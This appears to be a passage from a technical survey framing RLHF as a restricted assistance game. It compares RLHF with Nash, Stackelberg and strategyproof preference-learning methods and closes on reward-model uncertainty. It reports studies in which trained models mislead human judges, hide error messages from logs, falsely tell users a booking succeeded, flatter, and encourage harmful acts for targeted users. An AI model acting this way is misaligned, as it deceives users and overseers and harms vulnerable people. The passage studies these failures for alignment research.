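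Always following those requests can make a mistake permanent. Suppose the person always asks for the arm with the best record so far, and the assistant always pulls the arm the person has requested most. If the best arm gives poor results early on, the person may stop asking for it, and then neither will ever learn how good it is. The assistant can avoid this by trying every arm from time to time, less and less often, and otherwise pulling the most requested one. The pair will then settle on the best arm, as long as the person asks most often for whichever arm has the best record.

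People who learn well alone are not always the easiest to help. One simple strategy is to repeat an arm that has just given a reward and switch at random after one that hasn't. Someone who does this alone never stops pulling bad arms, but an assistant can infer from each request exactly whether the last pull gave a reward. In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, this strategy with a trained assistant earned an average of 3.5 fewer rewards than always pulling the best arm, compared with 3.2 fewer for the best strategy without an assistant.

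The assistant must be designed for a person who is still learning. When it assumed that the person already knew the best arm and made only random slips, four of the five learning strategies did worse than with no assistant. Wrong assumptions about how the person learns were often less harmful. An assistant trained for a learner who usually picks the best arm so far and occasionally chooses at random also helped the other three imperfect strategies. But one trained for a nearly optimal learner made most of them do worse.

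In another version, the assistant had to decide in each round whether to pull an arm itself or let the person choose one. The trained assistant first tried the arms so that the person could see the rewards they gave. It then let the person choose for a while, and spent the remaining rounds pulling the arm the person seemed to prefer.

An assistant can therefore help people who don't yet know their own goals, but it needs a model of how they learn. Chan and colleagues used simple programs in place of people and acknowledged that real learners may behave differently. The risk from a wrong model is greatest for strategies that treat requests purely as a code. Hadfield-Menell notes that such strategies can match the best possible learning, but can do arbitrarily badly if the assistant decodes the requests differently from how the person meant them.

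## RLHF as a restricted version of the assistance game

In the office-supplies game, the person makes two items while the assistant watches, and the assistant then works alone. Similarly, in RLHF, raters label comparisons, and the policy then writes responses without their help. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes RLHF as a special case of the assistance game in which the human can only state preferences. RLHF fits the structure of the game, but the evidence on whether training makes the policy behave like the game's assistant is much less favourable.

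### Matching the parts

| Assistance game | RLHF |
|---|---|
| Human | Rater |
| Assistant | Reward model and policy together |
| Hidden goal θ | What the rater values in a response |
| Human's actions | Picking one of two responses |
| Assistant's actions | Showing pairs during labelling, writing responses afterwards |
| State | The prompt and, during labelling, the two responses |
| Shared payoff | How good the policy's responses really are by the rater's standard |
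| Prior over goals | Whatever the reward model favours before it has any labels |

RLHF splits the assistant's role between two networks. The reward model estimates what the rater wants, and the policy acts on that estimate. In the assistance game, a single strategy does both, so the assistant can act differently when it is unsure what the person wants. The policy in RLHF receives only a score for each response, and the score doesn't indicate how many labels support it.

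RLHF leaves out several parts of the assistance game. Each prompt is a separate episode with one response, so there are no later states to plan for and no later payoffs to discount. The rater only judges finished responses and can't share the work, as the person in the kitchen game could by adding bread while the assistant fetched the meat. *AssistanceZero* draws the same contrast: RLHF treats the human as an outside source of feedback, while the game makes the human a second agent in the same environment. The payoff also leaves out the cost of queries, because the developer pays for labels from a separate budget.

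### A label as a noisy choice

To infer a goal from labels, one needs an assumption about how the goal produces them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer one that covers comparisons and many other kinds of behaviour. They treat whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options C. A *grounding function* ψ translates each option into something the agent could do, and the person tends to pick options whose translation has a high reward r:

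$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\kappa\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\big(\kappa\, r(\psi(c'))\big)}.$$

The number κ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. When κ is zero they choose at random, and when it is large they almost never make a mistake.

For a comparison, C contains only the two responses, and ψ maps each to itself. The formula then becomes σ(κ(r(y₁) − r(y₂))), which is the Bradley-Terry model with an extra factor κ. Choices alone determine only the product of κ and the reward gap, so they can't distinguish a strong preference from a consistent rater. For example, a rater with κ = 2 and a gap of 0.5 picks the better response 73% of the time, and so does a rater with κ = 1 and a gap of 1.

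Other behaviour fits the same formula with a different set of options. Someone demonstrating a task chooses among all the ways of doing it, while someone switching off a robot chooses between letting it do what it was about to do and making it stay still from then on.

A comparison is a rather narrow move in the assistance game because it is evidence only about qualities in which the two options differ. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that crosses a room with a rug in it. If both routes in a comparison end at the goal, the person's choice can show that they dislike tracks on the rug, but not that they want the robot to reach the goal. A demonstration is evidence that they want this, because they could have demonstrated a route that ended somewhere else. Labels comparing two chatbot responses have the same limit as the choice between routes.

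In principle, the agent can use Bayes' rule to update its belief about r after each label, as the assistant does after each human action in the game. Jeon and colleagues point out that this calculation is often intractable, so researchers either approximate it or use the single reward function that makes the labels most probable. Neural reward models are usually trained the second way.

### Communicating first and acting later

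*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) showed that reward learning in general is an assistance problem with two phases. In the first phase, the assistant can only ask questions, the human can only answer them, and no action earns a payoff. In the second phase, the human does nothing, and the assistant acts for a payoff that depends on the human's goal.

The assistant can learn nothing more in the second phase, so its best strategy, as in the office-supplies game, is to choose the actions with the highest average estimated reward. Fitting a reward model and then maximising its scores is therefore a sensible way to play this game, and it is optimal if the scores equal those averages.

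The agent's disadvantage comes from splitting the game into two phases. When a user types "Shorten this report", an assistant that can still learn may ask what they want. It could also begin with work that either goal requires, such as deleting repeated paragraphs, and see how the user reacts. An assistant in the second phase can no longer learn, so it has to act on the likelier guess. At the earlier odds of 60 to 40, it will be wrong 40% of the time, however carefully the raters labelled.

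### Three premises

The claim that RLHF is a cooperative game needs more than matching parts. It rests on three premises:

1. The rater and the agent share a payoff.
2. The rater's choices are informative moves about that payoff.
3. The trained policy is a best response to what those choices revealed.

Each can fail separately, and a change that repairs one can damage another.

### Whether the payoff is shared

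RLHF trains the policy on the reward model's score instead of the true payoff. Training therefore reinforces a response with a high score even if its true payoff is low, which would make it a failure in the assistance game.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, summarises the best-known study of this problem, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They optimised against an imperfect reward model and used a stronger one as a stand-in for true preference. Raising the imperfect model's score could eventually lower the stronger model's score. This *over-optimisation* occurred in both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged and returns the highest-scoring of n responses.

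Part of the explanation is that selecting responses with high scores favors those whose scores are too high. Suppose that a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and that both follow bell curves of the same width. On average, error then accounts for half of the top response's lead over the average response. This effect alone would make quality rise more slowly than the score, but would not make it fall. Quality falls once the policy reaches responses where changes that raise the score further also make the response worse, such as adding padding that the reward model scores as thoroughness.

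Even a reward model that predicted raters perfectly could still reward bad outputs, because raters can misjudge quality. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested raters' judgment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks for which they already knew the correct results. In the first, a model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and 35 people had three minutes to judge each one. In the second, a model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests.

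With a reward model trained on public chatbot preferences, RLHF raised judges' approval of the answers by 9.4 percentage points but barely changed how many were correct. The judges' error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2%. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers the judges accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. For programs, approval rose by 14.3 points and the error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The programming experiment used no learned reward model and instead rewarded passing the two easiest tests, a stand-in for how the student judges checked programs. Although nobody had trained them to mislead, the models gave made-up supporting evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests people tended to run. Both models were small, with about seven billion parameters.

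Lang and colleagues had given a theoretical reason to expect this earlier the same year. In their setting the policy sees everything that happens, while the rater sees only part of it, such as a log file. Let J(π) be the true expected payoff of a policy and J_obs(π) the payoff that the rater would estimate from what they see. If Ē⁺ and Ē⁻ are the average amounts by which the rater overestimates and underestimates, then

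$$J_{\mathrm{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \bar{E}^{+}(\pi) - \bar{E}^{-}(\pi).$$

With unlimited labels, RLHF produces a policy π_obs that maximises J_obs. Suppose π_obs is not truly optimal, and a truly optimal policy π* does not maximise J_obs. Replacing π* with π_obs then lowers J and raises J_obs, so it must raise Ē⁺ or lower Ē⁻. Lang and colleagues call a rise in Ē⁺ that makes the policy look better *deceptive inflation*, and a fall in Ē⁻ at the expense of the true payoff *overjustification*. A doctoral student overjustifies by spending a whole supervision meeting explaining last week's work, which keeps the supervisor well informed but leaves no time to plan the next step. The theorem also covers DPO, because DPO fits the same judgements.

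Their main example is an agent that installs software and can keep error messages out of the log. Suppose that half of all attempts succeed, and that a success is worth 10, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6. Showing errors is then worth 2.5 on average, and hiding them is worth 2. But a hidden failure leaves a silent log, and so does never trying, which is worth 0. If the rater thinks concealment is only 10% likely, they will value a silent log at −0.6 and a policy of hiding errors at 4.7. RLHF will teach the agent to hide errors unless the rater thinks a silent log is more than 83% likely to conceal a failure. Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In a second example, the agent prints long logs that nobody wants in order to prove that it did the work.

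Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, without using a reward model. Their algorithm learned from single responses that simulated users rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The users wanted emotional support, help with a booking, advice on a risky decision or answers to political questions.

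Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking task, the tool failed, and users tended to rate the assistant lower if it mentioned the error. The policy learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip. In the support conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence when the user wanted it to. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of these users reward such replies. The policy learned to identify those users from their descriptions and encourage them, while behaving properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change.

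The simulated users were language models with instructions about what to reward, and Williams and colleagues call one of the setups unrealistic. Their results therefore show what a policy can learn from users like these, but not how common such users are. Paid raters are harder to exploit, because the policy usually has no information about the person who will judge it and can only use weaknesses that many raters share. Deployed systems have had milder versions of the problem. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable.

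### Two defences: fresh labels and the KL penalty

Repeated rounds of labelling are a good defence against the reward model's mistakes, because raters can mark down the responses it overrates, but extra rounds can't correct the raters' own mistakes. Williams and colleagues collected new feedback on the current policy in every round, and this feedback made its behaviour steadily more extreme. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found a similar limit in *Alignment Tampering*. When the policy's better responses also had an unwanted bias, repeated rounds did not remove the bias without lowering quality, because a label records which response is better but not why.

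The KL penalty limits how far a faulty score can shift the policy, but the policy still moves in the wrong direction. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that even the exact optimum of the penalised objective can amplify a bias in the labels. Suppose a user states something false, the reference model agrees half the time and corrects the user half the time, and 55% of raters prefer agreement. The fitted reward for agreeing is then 0.2 higher than the reward for correcting. At β = 1 the policy agrees 55% of the time, but at β = 0.1 it agrees 88% of the time. A reference model that is already confident in the correction offers more protection. If it agreed only 1% of the time, the policy at β = 0.1 would agree 7% of the time.

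Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models have such a bias, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, best-of-n sampling made the model more sycophantic as n grew, and on the others it made the model more truthful. Although the reward models scored corrections higher on most prompts, a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall than its supervised starting point.

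The rater and the policy share a payoff only approximately. The approximation is good when raters can check the responses and the policy's responses stay similar to the ones they labelled, and it gets worse as the task becomes harder to judge.

### What a rater's choice reveals

If raters see everything and choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, unlimited comparisons determine every score up to an added constant, which is enough to identify the optimal policy. Lang and colleagues start from this result and then drop the assumption that raters see everything.

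The assistance game also assumes that the person who acts knows the goal. In RLHF, the rater is usually not the user, so a label is evidence about the rater's guess at what the user wanted. The user may not know what they want either, like the slot-machine players in Chan and colleagues' work.

A rater's limited view causes problems even when the designer knows exactly what the rater saw and believed. In the installation example, a success looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The labels can therefore determine only an average value for the two kinds of success, and they are consistent with a reward function that greatly overvalues success with suppressed errors. Lang and colleagues tried modelling the rater's view in four small simulations where ordinary RLHF had failed. This led to the optimal policy in three of them, though they attributed one of the three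 to luck. Because the simulated rater's beliefs were fully known, these results are closer to an upper bound on the method's performance than to a test with people.

Some labels may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on survey research in which people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. In the two datasets of human feedback on AI that they examined, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases, and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistency were only random noise, it should have mostly averaged out. However, these results depend on contested judgements of harm, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one response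 is clearly better.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of AI responses and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as their choice, and 91% of the time they didn't object. Many justified the wrong response in detail. An ordinary labelling task has no such swap, so it would have recorded their original choices. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people hold these preferences loosely, and that their written reasons are a poor check on the labels, than that the labels are wrong.

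Wu's other experiments are more worrying for developers. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels in a training set, the smaller of two reward models lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy, too little for most people to notice. Reversing the 30% of labels on which the two responses were closest nearly destroyed the useful signal, while reversing the 30% with the clearest difference left it largely intact. When Wu reversed half of all labels at random, the labels contained no information, and best-of-n selection was no better than picking a response at random, even though the reward model's scores still rose as n increased.

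One remedy is to have users label responses to their own prompts, so that the person who knows the goal gives the feedback. But this also gives the policy information about the person judging it, which is how Williams and colleagues' policy could single out vulnerable users. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but have not tested, that users who hold a misconception expressed in their prompt will reward responses that confirm it, so an independent rater may produce a less sycophantic model. If they are right, a developer has to trade off a rater's knowledge of the goal against the rater's independence from the user.

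### Whether the policy is a best response

Discarding uncertainty, a common objection to reward models, isn't necessarily a mistake in the two-phase game. The best response depends only on each response's average reward over the possible reward functions, which a single score can represent. But the usual score comes from the one reward function that best fits the labels, so it isn't that average.

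Suppose two reward functions remain plausible, with probabilities of 55% and 45%. Both give response A a score of 1. The more probable function gives response B a score of 2, and the other gives it −4, perhaps because B contains medical advice that could be dangerous. A policy that maximises the more probable function writes B. But B's average score is 0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 4 = −0.7, so A is the better response. More labels would narrow the difference between maximising the more probable function and maximising the average. The difference is largest for responses unlike any that raters have seen, and maximising the score tends to lead the policy towards those responses.

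Keeping several reward models and averaging them would fix this example. A developer can be more cautious and also subtract a penalty from the score when the models disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes a version of this based on disagreement between raters. One of its three simulated raters is reliable, one finds deceptive outcomes moderately attractive, and one scores them erratically. The agent discounts outcomes on which the raters' scores vary. This can protect against errors that only some raters make, but if all three made the same error, their scores would agree and the agent would apply no discount.

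The KL penalty does not preserve uncertainty about human goals. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, interprets training with the penalty as Bayesian inference, where the reference model is the prior, human preferences are the evidence, and the optimal policy π* is the posterior. This explains why the penalty belongs in the objective. Without it, the optimum would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response. But π* is a distribution over responses, not over goals, and its spread depends on the developer's choice of β rather than on the amount of evidence. In the running example, π* produces the better response 73% of the time at β = 1, whether the score gap came from 11 raters in 15 or from 11,000 in 15,000.

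The two-phase game no longer describes the situation once people use the model, because a user can answer questions. Training on single responses gives the policy little reason to ask them. The reward model scores a clarifying question as a finished reply and gives no credit for the better response it would make possible on the next turn. *AssistanceZero* makes the same criticism and adds that such training also discourages hedging. Raters may like a well-placed question, and then the reward model will score it highly, but the score will reflect how the question looked to them rather than how much the answer would help.

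Training with the right payoff doesn't guarantee a best response either. *AssistanceZero* used PPO, the standard RLHF algorithm, to train an assistant in a true assistance game. The task was to help a simulated person build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. The person needed about 200 actions alone and about as many with the PPO assistant. The basic version of the assistant built none of the house, and tuned versions built at most 7%. Most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lowered its reward, so it learned to build very little. An algorithm that learned to predict the person's goal separately from deciding how to act built 27%, and the person needed only 158 actions. Policies trained with RLHF avoid this difficulty only because their payoff is a score they can always observe.

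### What the game explains and what it hides

In the assistance game, a comparison, like a question to a user, is valuable only if the answer could change what the policy later does. Comparing two responses that the policy would never write may improve the reward model considerably and still have no value. Random selection doesn't take this into account, which is a reason to choose comparisons deliberately. Labels also lose value as the policy changes, because they compare responses that were options for an earlier policy.

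The assistance game is less helpful for describing the human, because it has one person with one goal, while a reward model is fitted to the choices of many people. If 60% of raters want a summary and 40% want the text trimmed, the fitted reward gap of 0.41 describes someone with a mild preference for summaries, even though every actual rater may have a firm preference one way or the other. The game also leaves out the developer, who hires the raters, writes their instructions, sets β and decides when training stops. When the instructions tell raters what to count as harmful, part of the hidden goal is the developer's.

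The game also describes an assistant that acts on its beliefs about goals. RLHF only adjusts a network until its responses score well on the training prompts. Many different networks could give those responses, and some would contain nothing like a belief about what the user wants. We can therefore test a trained policy against an optimal assistant's readiness to ask questions or accept correction, but that readiness does not predict how the policy will behave on prompts unlike those in its training.

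## Other games found in preference learning

Papers on preference training often use the terms "players" and "equilibria" for games other than the assistance game. Cai, Zhao and colleagues surveyed this work in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (August 2026). Of the 14 methods they list for learning broadly shared preferences, 13 are contests between two policies. Three other methods are leader-follower games, and four are games among several parties whose preferences conflict. The few cooperative games in the survey pair one AI model with another, and the survey does not cite the original paper on assistance games.

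The table sets the assistance game, in the first row, beside the others.

| Players | What each player wants | Order of play | Question the game answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person and an assistant | The same payoff, which only the person knows at first | Both act at every step | How can the assistant learn the goal while helping? |
| Two policies | To write the response that people prefer | Both at once | Which policy can no rival beat? |
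| A policy and a reward model | The policy wants high scores, the reward model accurate predictions | Policy, then reward model | How should a policy act if its responses become the reward model's training data? |
| A first response and a second | To be the preferred response | The second player sees the first response | Which response is hardest to beat, and what beats it? |
| Several raters | A trained policy that suits them personally | The developer fixes the method, then raters label | Which methods give raters no reason to misreport? |

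### Two policies under one preference model

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replaced the reward model with a *preference model*. This network reads a prompt and two responses and estimates P(y ≻ y′), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Neither response gets a score of its own. Two policies, π and π′, then each write a response. The first earns P(π ≻ π′), its average chance of being preferred, and the second earns 1 − P(π ≻ π′), so one can gain only what the other loses. The aim is to find

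$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

When both players use π*, neither can do better by changing its policy alone, which makes the pair a *Nash equilibrium*. No other policy's responses beat those of π* more than half the time. People supply the labels for the preference model beforehand and take no part in the game.

The approach differs most from RLHF when preferences form a cycle. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. If they compare every pair equally often, each response wins half its comparisons. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are therefore equal, and the reward model predicts an even split for every pair. Training on equal scores leaves the policy identical to the reference model, even if that model nearly always produces A.

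In the Nash game, a policy that always writes A loses 70% of the time to a rival that always writes C. More generally, if a policy writes the three responses with probabilities p_A, p_B and p_C, a rival that always writes C wins with probability

$$0.7\,p_A + 0.3\,p_B + 0.5\,p_C.$$

If the policy writes A, B and C equally often, each of them beats it half the time. Any uneven mixture loses to at least one of them more than half the time. For example, if the policy writes A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, C beats it 55% of the time. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium is therefore to write each response a third of the time. Munos and colleagues also proved that a version of the game with the penalty has exactly one equilibrium.

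The combined preferences of a group can form a cycle even if every rater is consistent. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) uses an old example from voting theory. One third of people rank three responses A > B > C, another third B > C > A, and the rest C > A > B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A.

They also show that with a cycle, the response a reward model scores highest depends on which pairs the raters compared. In the 70% example, suppose nobody compares A with C. The fitted scores then put A 0.85 above B and B 0.85 above C, which implies that A beats C 84% of the time, when C actually wins 70%. Leaving out a different pair would give a different response the highest score. A preference model can represent the cycle, and Munos and colleagues expect it to depend less on which policy wrote the responses,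 so a developer could keep it from one round to the next. It still has to extrapolate to pairs unlike any in its training data.

Their experiment, on summarizing text, gives only weak evidence for the method. They trained several policies against opponents that blended the current policy with the starting one. In comparisons judged by PaLM 2, a large language model, the best of these policies beat an RLHF baseline about 60% of the time, but a policy trained purely against itself won only 49%. Munos and colleagues said they did not intend the test to show that either approach was better, since the two relied on different learned models.

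The Nash game is a better model than the cooperative one when no single goal lies behind the labels. In an assistance game, θ gives every response a definite payoff, so a cycle in the preferences can only be a mistake. Munos and colleagues argue that the mixed policy also reflects the diversity of people's preferences better than a single favourite does. That is true of their example, which contains a cycle, but disagreement alone doesn't produce a mixture. If 60% of people want a report summarized and 40% want it trimmed, the equilibrium without a KL penalty is to summarize every time. The game also counts a slight preference as much as a strong one. As Pásztor and colleagues point out, a policy that picks among three responses at random may be unwelcome where users need consistent answers.

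### The policy leads and the reward model follows

In a *Stackelberg game*, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, one player commits to a move and the other responds to it. The leader can choose with that response in mind. STA-RLHF, which Makar-Limanov and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies this to repeated rounds of RLHF, with the policy as leader and the reward model as follower. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse the same game, which one can write as

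$$\max_{\pi}\; V\big(\pi, r^*(\pi)\big), \qquad r^*(\pi) = \arg\min_{r}\, L(\pi, r).$$

V is the usual RLHF objective, and L is the reward model's error on responses generated by the policy π. Changing the policy changes V directly, but it also changes the data used to train the next reward model, and therefore the scores that model gives. Ordinary repeated RLHF accounts only for the direct effect. STA-RLHF nests one optimization inside the other to look for a solution, while Gauthier and colleagues derive the missing term for the indirect effect.

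They argue that omitting it can lead to *alignment collapse*, in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors and retraining on the resulting data reinforces them. In small simulations, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people valued. Their remedy penalizes the policy according to its influence on the next reward model. This prevented collapse in those simulations and in a language model with one billion parameters.

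A policy that takes retraining into account is not automatically safer. The leader is still optimized for high scores, and it could get them by writing responses that lead the next reward model to give higher scores. The term that Gauthier and colleagues derive gives such responses a bonus. They claim that the equilibrium is better aligned only in some settings, so the case for it rests more on their experiments than on the structure of the game.

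Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, reverse the roles. The reward model's provider moves first and wants to maximize the user's payoff. The policy then maximizes the reward it receives minus the KL penalty. In their example, the reference model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If the provider reports those values at β = 1, the policy gives the neutral answer 23% of the time and the user gets 1.23 on average. If the provider reports 0 and 3 instead, the policy gives the neutral answer 69% of the time and the user gets 1.69 on average.

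With only two responses, this exaggeration has the same effect as cutting β to a third of its value. With more responses and an upper limit B on the reward, the best reward is B for every response the user values above some threshold and 0 for every response below it. The threshold differs between prompts and equals the average value the resulting policy delivers. The limit matters because an unlimited reward would remove the KL penalty's protection.

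Unlike the assistance game, these two games show how the reward model and the policy each change what is best for the other, but neither includes a person who could answer a question. The policy-first game better describes repeated labelling rounds, and the reward-first game better describes a developer who must work with a biased reference model.

### One response leads and another follows

Pásztor and colleagues use the leader-follower structure differently. The leader writes a response, and the follower reads it before writing its own. The payoffs are the same as in the Nash game. In the 70% cycle, the follower answers A with C, C with B and B with A, and wins 70% of the time. The leader gains nothing by randomizing, because the follower sees which response was chosen. If the cycle is uneven, the leader writes the response that the follower's best reply beats least often.

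Pásztor and colleagues see the follower mainly as a way to produce a second draft. Suppose a user's favourite is one of the three responses and the policy doesn't know which. Three independent draws from the even mixture include the favourite about 70% of the time. A first response followed by two follower moves always includes it, because together they cover all three responses in the cycle.

The experiments used a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and a preference model fitted to about 12,000 human-labelled dialogues. The method's first responses did about as well as those of a policy trained with Nash learning. The table shows how often the preference model favoured the follower's second responses.

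| Follower's response compared with | Follower preferred |
|---|---|
| The original model | 80% |
| A policy trained with RLHF | 66% |
| A policy trained with Nash learning | 59% |
| The leader's first response | 60.5% |

The follower needs two responses where the other policies need one, so part of its lead could come from having a second try. A further test suggests that the training matters more. When Pásztor and colleagues told the other policies to improve their own answers, the revision was preferred 49% of the time for the Nash policy and 40% for the RLHF policy. However, all of these judgments came from the preference model, not from human raters.

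The results on a model with eight billion parameters are mixed. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares responses, training raised the length-corrected win rate from 9% to 35% for the leader and 45% for the follower. On IFEval, which checks whether responses follow instructions that a program can verify, the leader rose from 67% to 72% but the follower fell to 62%. The follower's longer prompt may explain some of that fall, since the untrained model also did worse when asked to revise an answer.

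This game suits a user who can reject a draft and ask for another, which single-response RLHF doesn't represent. But the follower improves the draft according to the preferences of the people who labelled the data, without learning why this user rejected it. In an assistance game, the assistant would treat the rejection as evidence about θ. Pásztor and colleagues leave asking the user questions to future work. Other researchers have used the leader-follower structure differently. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), for example, rewards finding pairs of responses on which five preference models disagree.

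### Raters who want different things

Besides being misled about a response, raters can knowingly misreport their preferences to move the policy toward what they want. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study this behaviour in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A method is *strategyproof* if no rater can gain by labelling dishonestly, whatever the others do.

One of their examples has two raters, two possible responses, and two qualities that matter, which we can call detail and warmth. Response A scores 0.5 on each, while response B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. The first rater cares only about detail and the second only about warmth. The developer trains the policy to maximize the sum of the two raters' payoffs.

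| | Value of A | Value of B | Policy writes | First rater gets | Second rater gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.75 + 0 = 0.75 | A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First rater pretends to dislike warmth | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.75 + 0 = 0.75 | B | 0.75 | 0 |

The first rater only needs to label comparisons as if they disliked warmth. The person in the office-supplies game also acted against their immediate preference, but that signal raised a payoff they shared with the assistant. Here, the first rater gains 0.25 while the second loses 0.5.

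In the worst case, one dishonest rater can reduce the value of the policy to almost nothing by claiming to care intensely about a quality that matters to nobody. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that any fully strategyproof method can also do badly, achieving as little as 1/k of the best possible total value with k raters. Their proof uses the classic theorem that, with three or more options, a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or consider only two of the options.

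Their remedy avoids most of this loss but lets raters gain a little by lying. It fits a separate reward function to each rater's labels and takes the median weight that raters put on each quality. Suppose three raters put weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 on detail. If the third claims a weight of 9, the average jumps from 0.53 to 3.23, but the median stays at 0.5. Because the weights are estimates, the method then picks the policy with the best worst-case value over the plausible medians. The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels each rater gives, and with enough raters and labels the policy approaches the best one.

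The guarantee requires rewards that are weighted sums of known qualities, and a policy that can adjust each quality independently. The two-response example breaks the second condition, because the policy can add detail there only by giving up warmth. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved their results but did not test them on a language model. Other researchers have proposed paying raters in a way that makes honesty worthwhile, or giving more weight over time to raters who prove accurate. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

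How well this game fits depends on who is labelling. A contractor paid by the hour has little stake in the finished model, so carelessness is probably a bigger problem than strategy. Raters have more incentive to exaggerate when they are users, companies or political groups who will live with the result, particularly if each supplies a large share of the labels. An assistant that assumes the cooperative game would then treat deliberate exaggeration as sincere evidence about θ, and more labels from the same people would only make it more confident in the exaggerated preferences.

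## Measuring uncertainty about what people prefer

A reward model's scores don't show how many labels support them. To decide which comparisons to ask for, a developer needs to distinguish uncertainty that more labels would reduce from disagreement that they wouldn't resolve.

### Four reasons for an even prediction

Suppose a reward model predicts that raters will prefer a summary of a report to a trimmed version half the time. There are at least four possible reasons.

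| Reason for predicting 0.5 | Would more labels reduce the uncertainty? |
|---|---|
| The model has seen few similar comparisons | Yes |
| Each rater's choice is partly random | No, though they show how random the choices are |
| Raters want different things | Only if the model can tell the raters apart |
| The model's formula can't represent the preferences | No, and the model may become surer of a wrong prediction |

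*Epistemic* uncertainty shrinks as more raters compare the same two responses. If 11 raters in 15 prefer one response, the estimated share is 73%, with a standard error of 11 percentage points. If 11,000 in 15,000 prefer it, the standard error is less than half a point, but the next rater will still choose the other response about 27% of the time.

Some of that remaining uncertainty comes from individual raters contradicting themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored. In one dataset, the median rater gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of these pairs, and in another on about a third. The prompts were not identical, so some of the gaps may be justified. Random errors average out over many labels, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a rater's state during labelling distort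 the labels systematically. For example, if all raters became less careful late in a session, extra labels from that part of the session would repeat the same errors.

Raters often disagree for reasons other than error. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists ambiguous wording, subjective interpretation and differing values among the causes. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) cites evidence that disagreement on subjective tasks is reproducible, and trains judge models to predict the distribution of opinions instead of a single verdict.

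To measure that spread directly, a developer needs several raters for each comparison. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four public datasets that have several raters per comparison, with roughly 8,000 to 40,000 comparisons each. Even with ten raters, a five-to-five split could come from ten people guessing or from two groups with firm and opposite views. Asking the same ten people again would help distinguish these cases, because people with firm views would mostly repeat their answers.

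A reward model that is also given each rater's identity could learn that one person prefers summaries and another prefers trimmed texts. More labels from each person would then reduce uncertainty that had looked like noise. So whether uncertainty counts as epistemic or as noise depends partly on the model's inputs.

More labels can't correct a formula that doesn't fit people's preferences. In the earlier example of a 70% cycle, they only reduce a Bradley-Terry model's uncertainty about its 50-50 predictions.

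### Separating disagreement from noise

The usual way to isolate epistemic uncertainty is to take several reward models that all fit the existing labels reasonably well and see where their predictions differ. If Y is the next label and θ stands for the choice of reward model, then

$$\underbrace{H(Y)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(Y\mid\theta)\big]}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{I(Y;\theta)}_{\text{mutual information}}.$$

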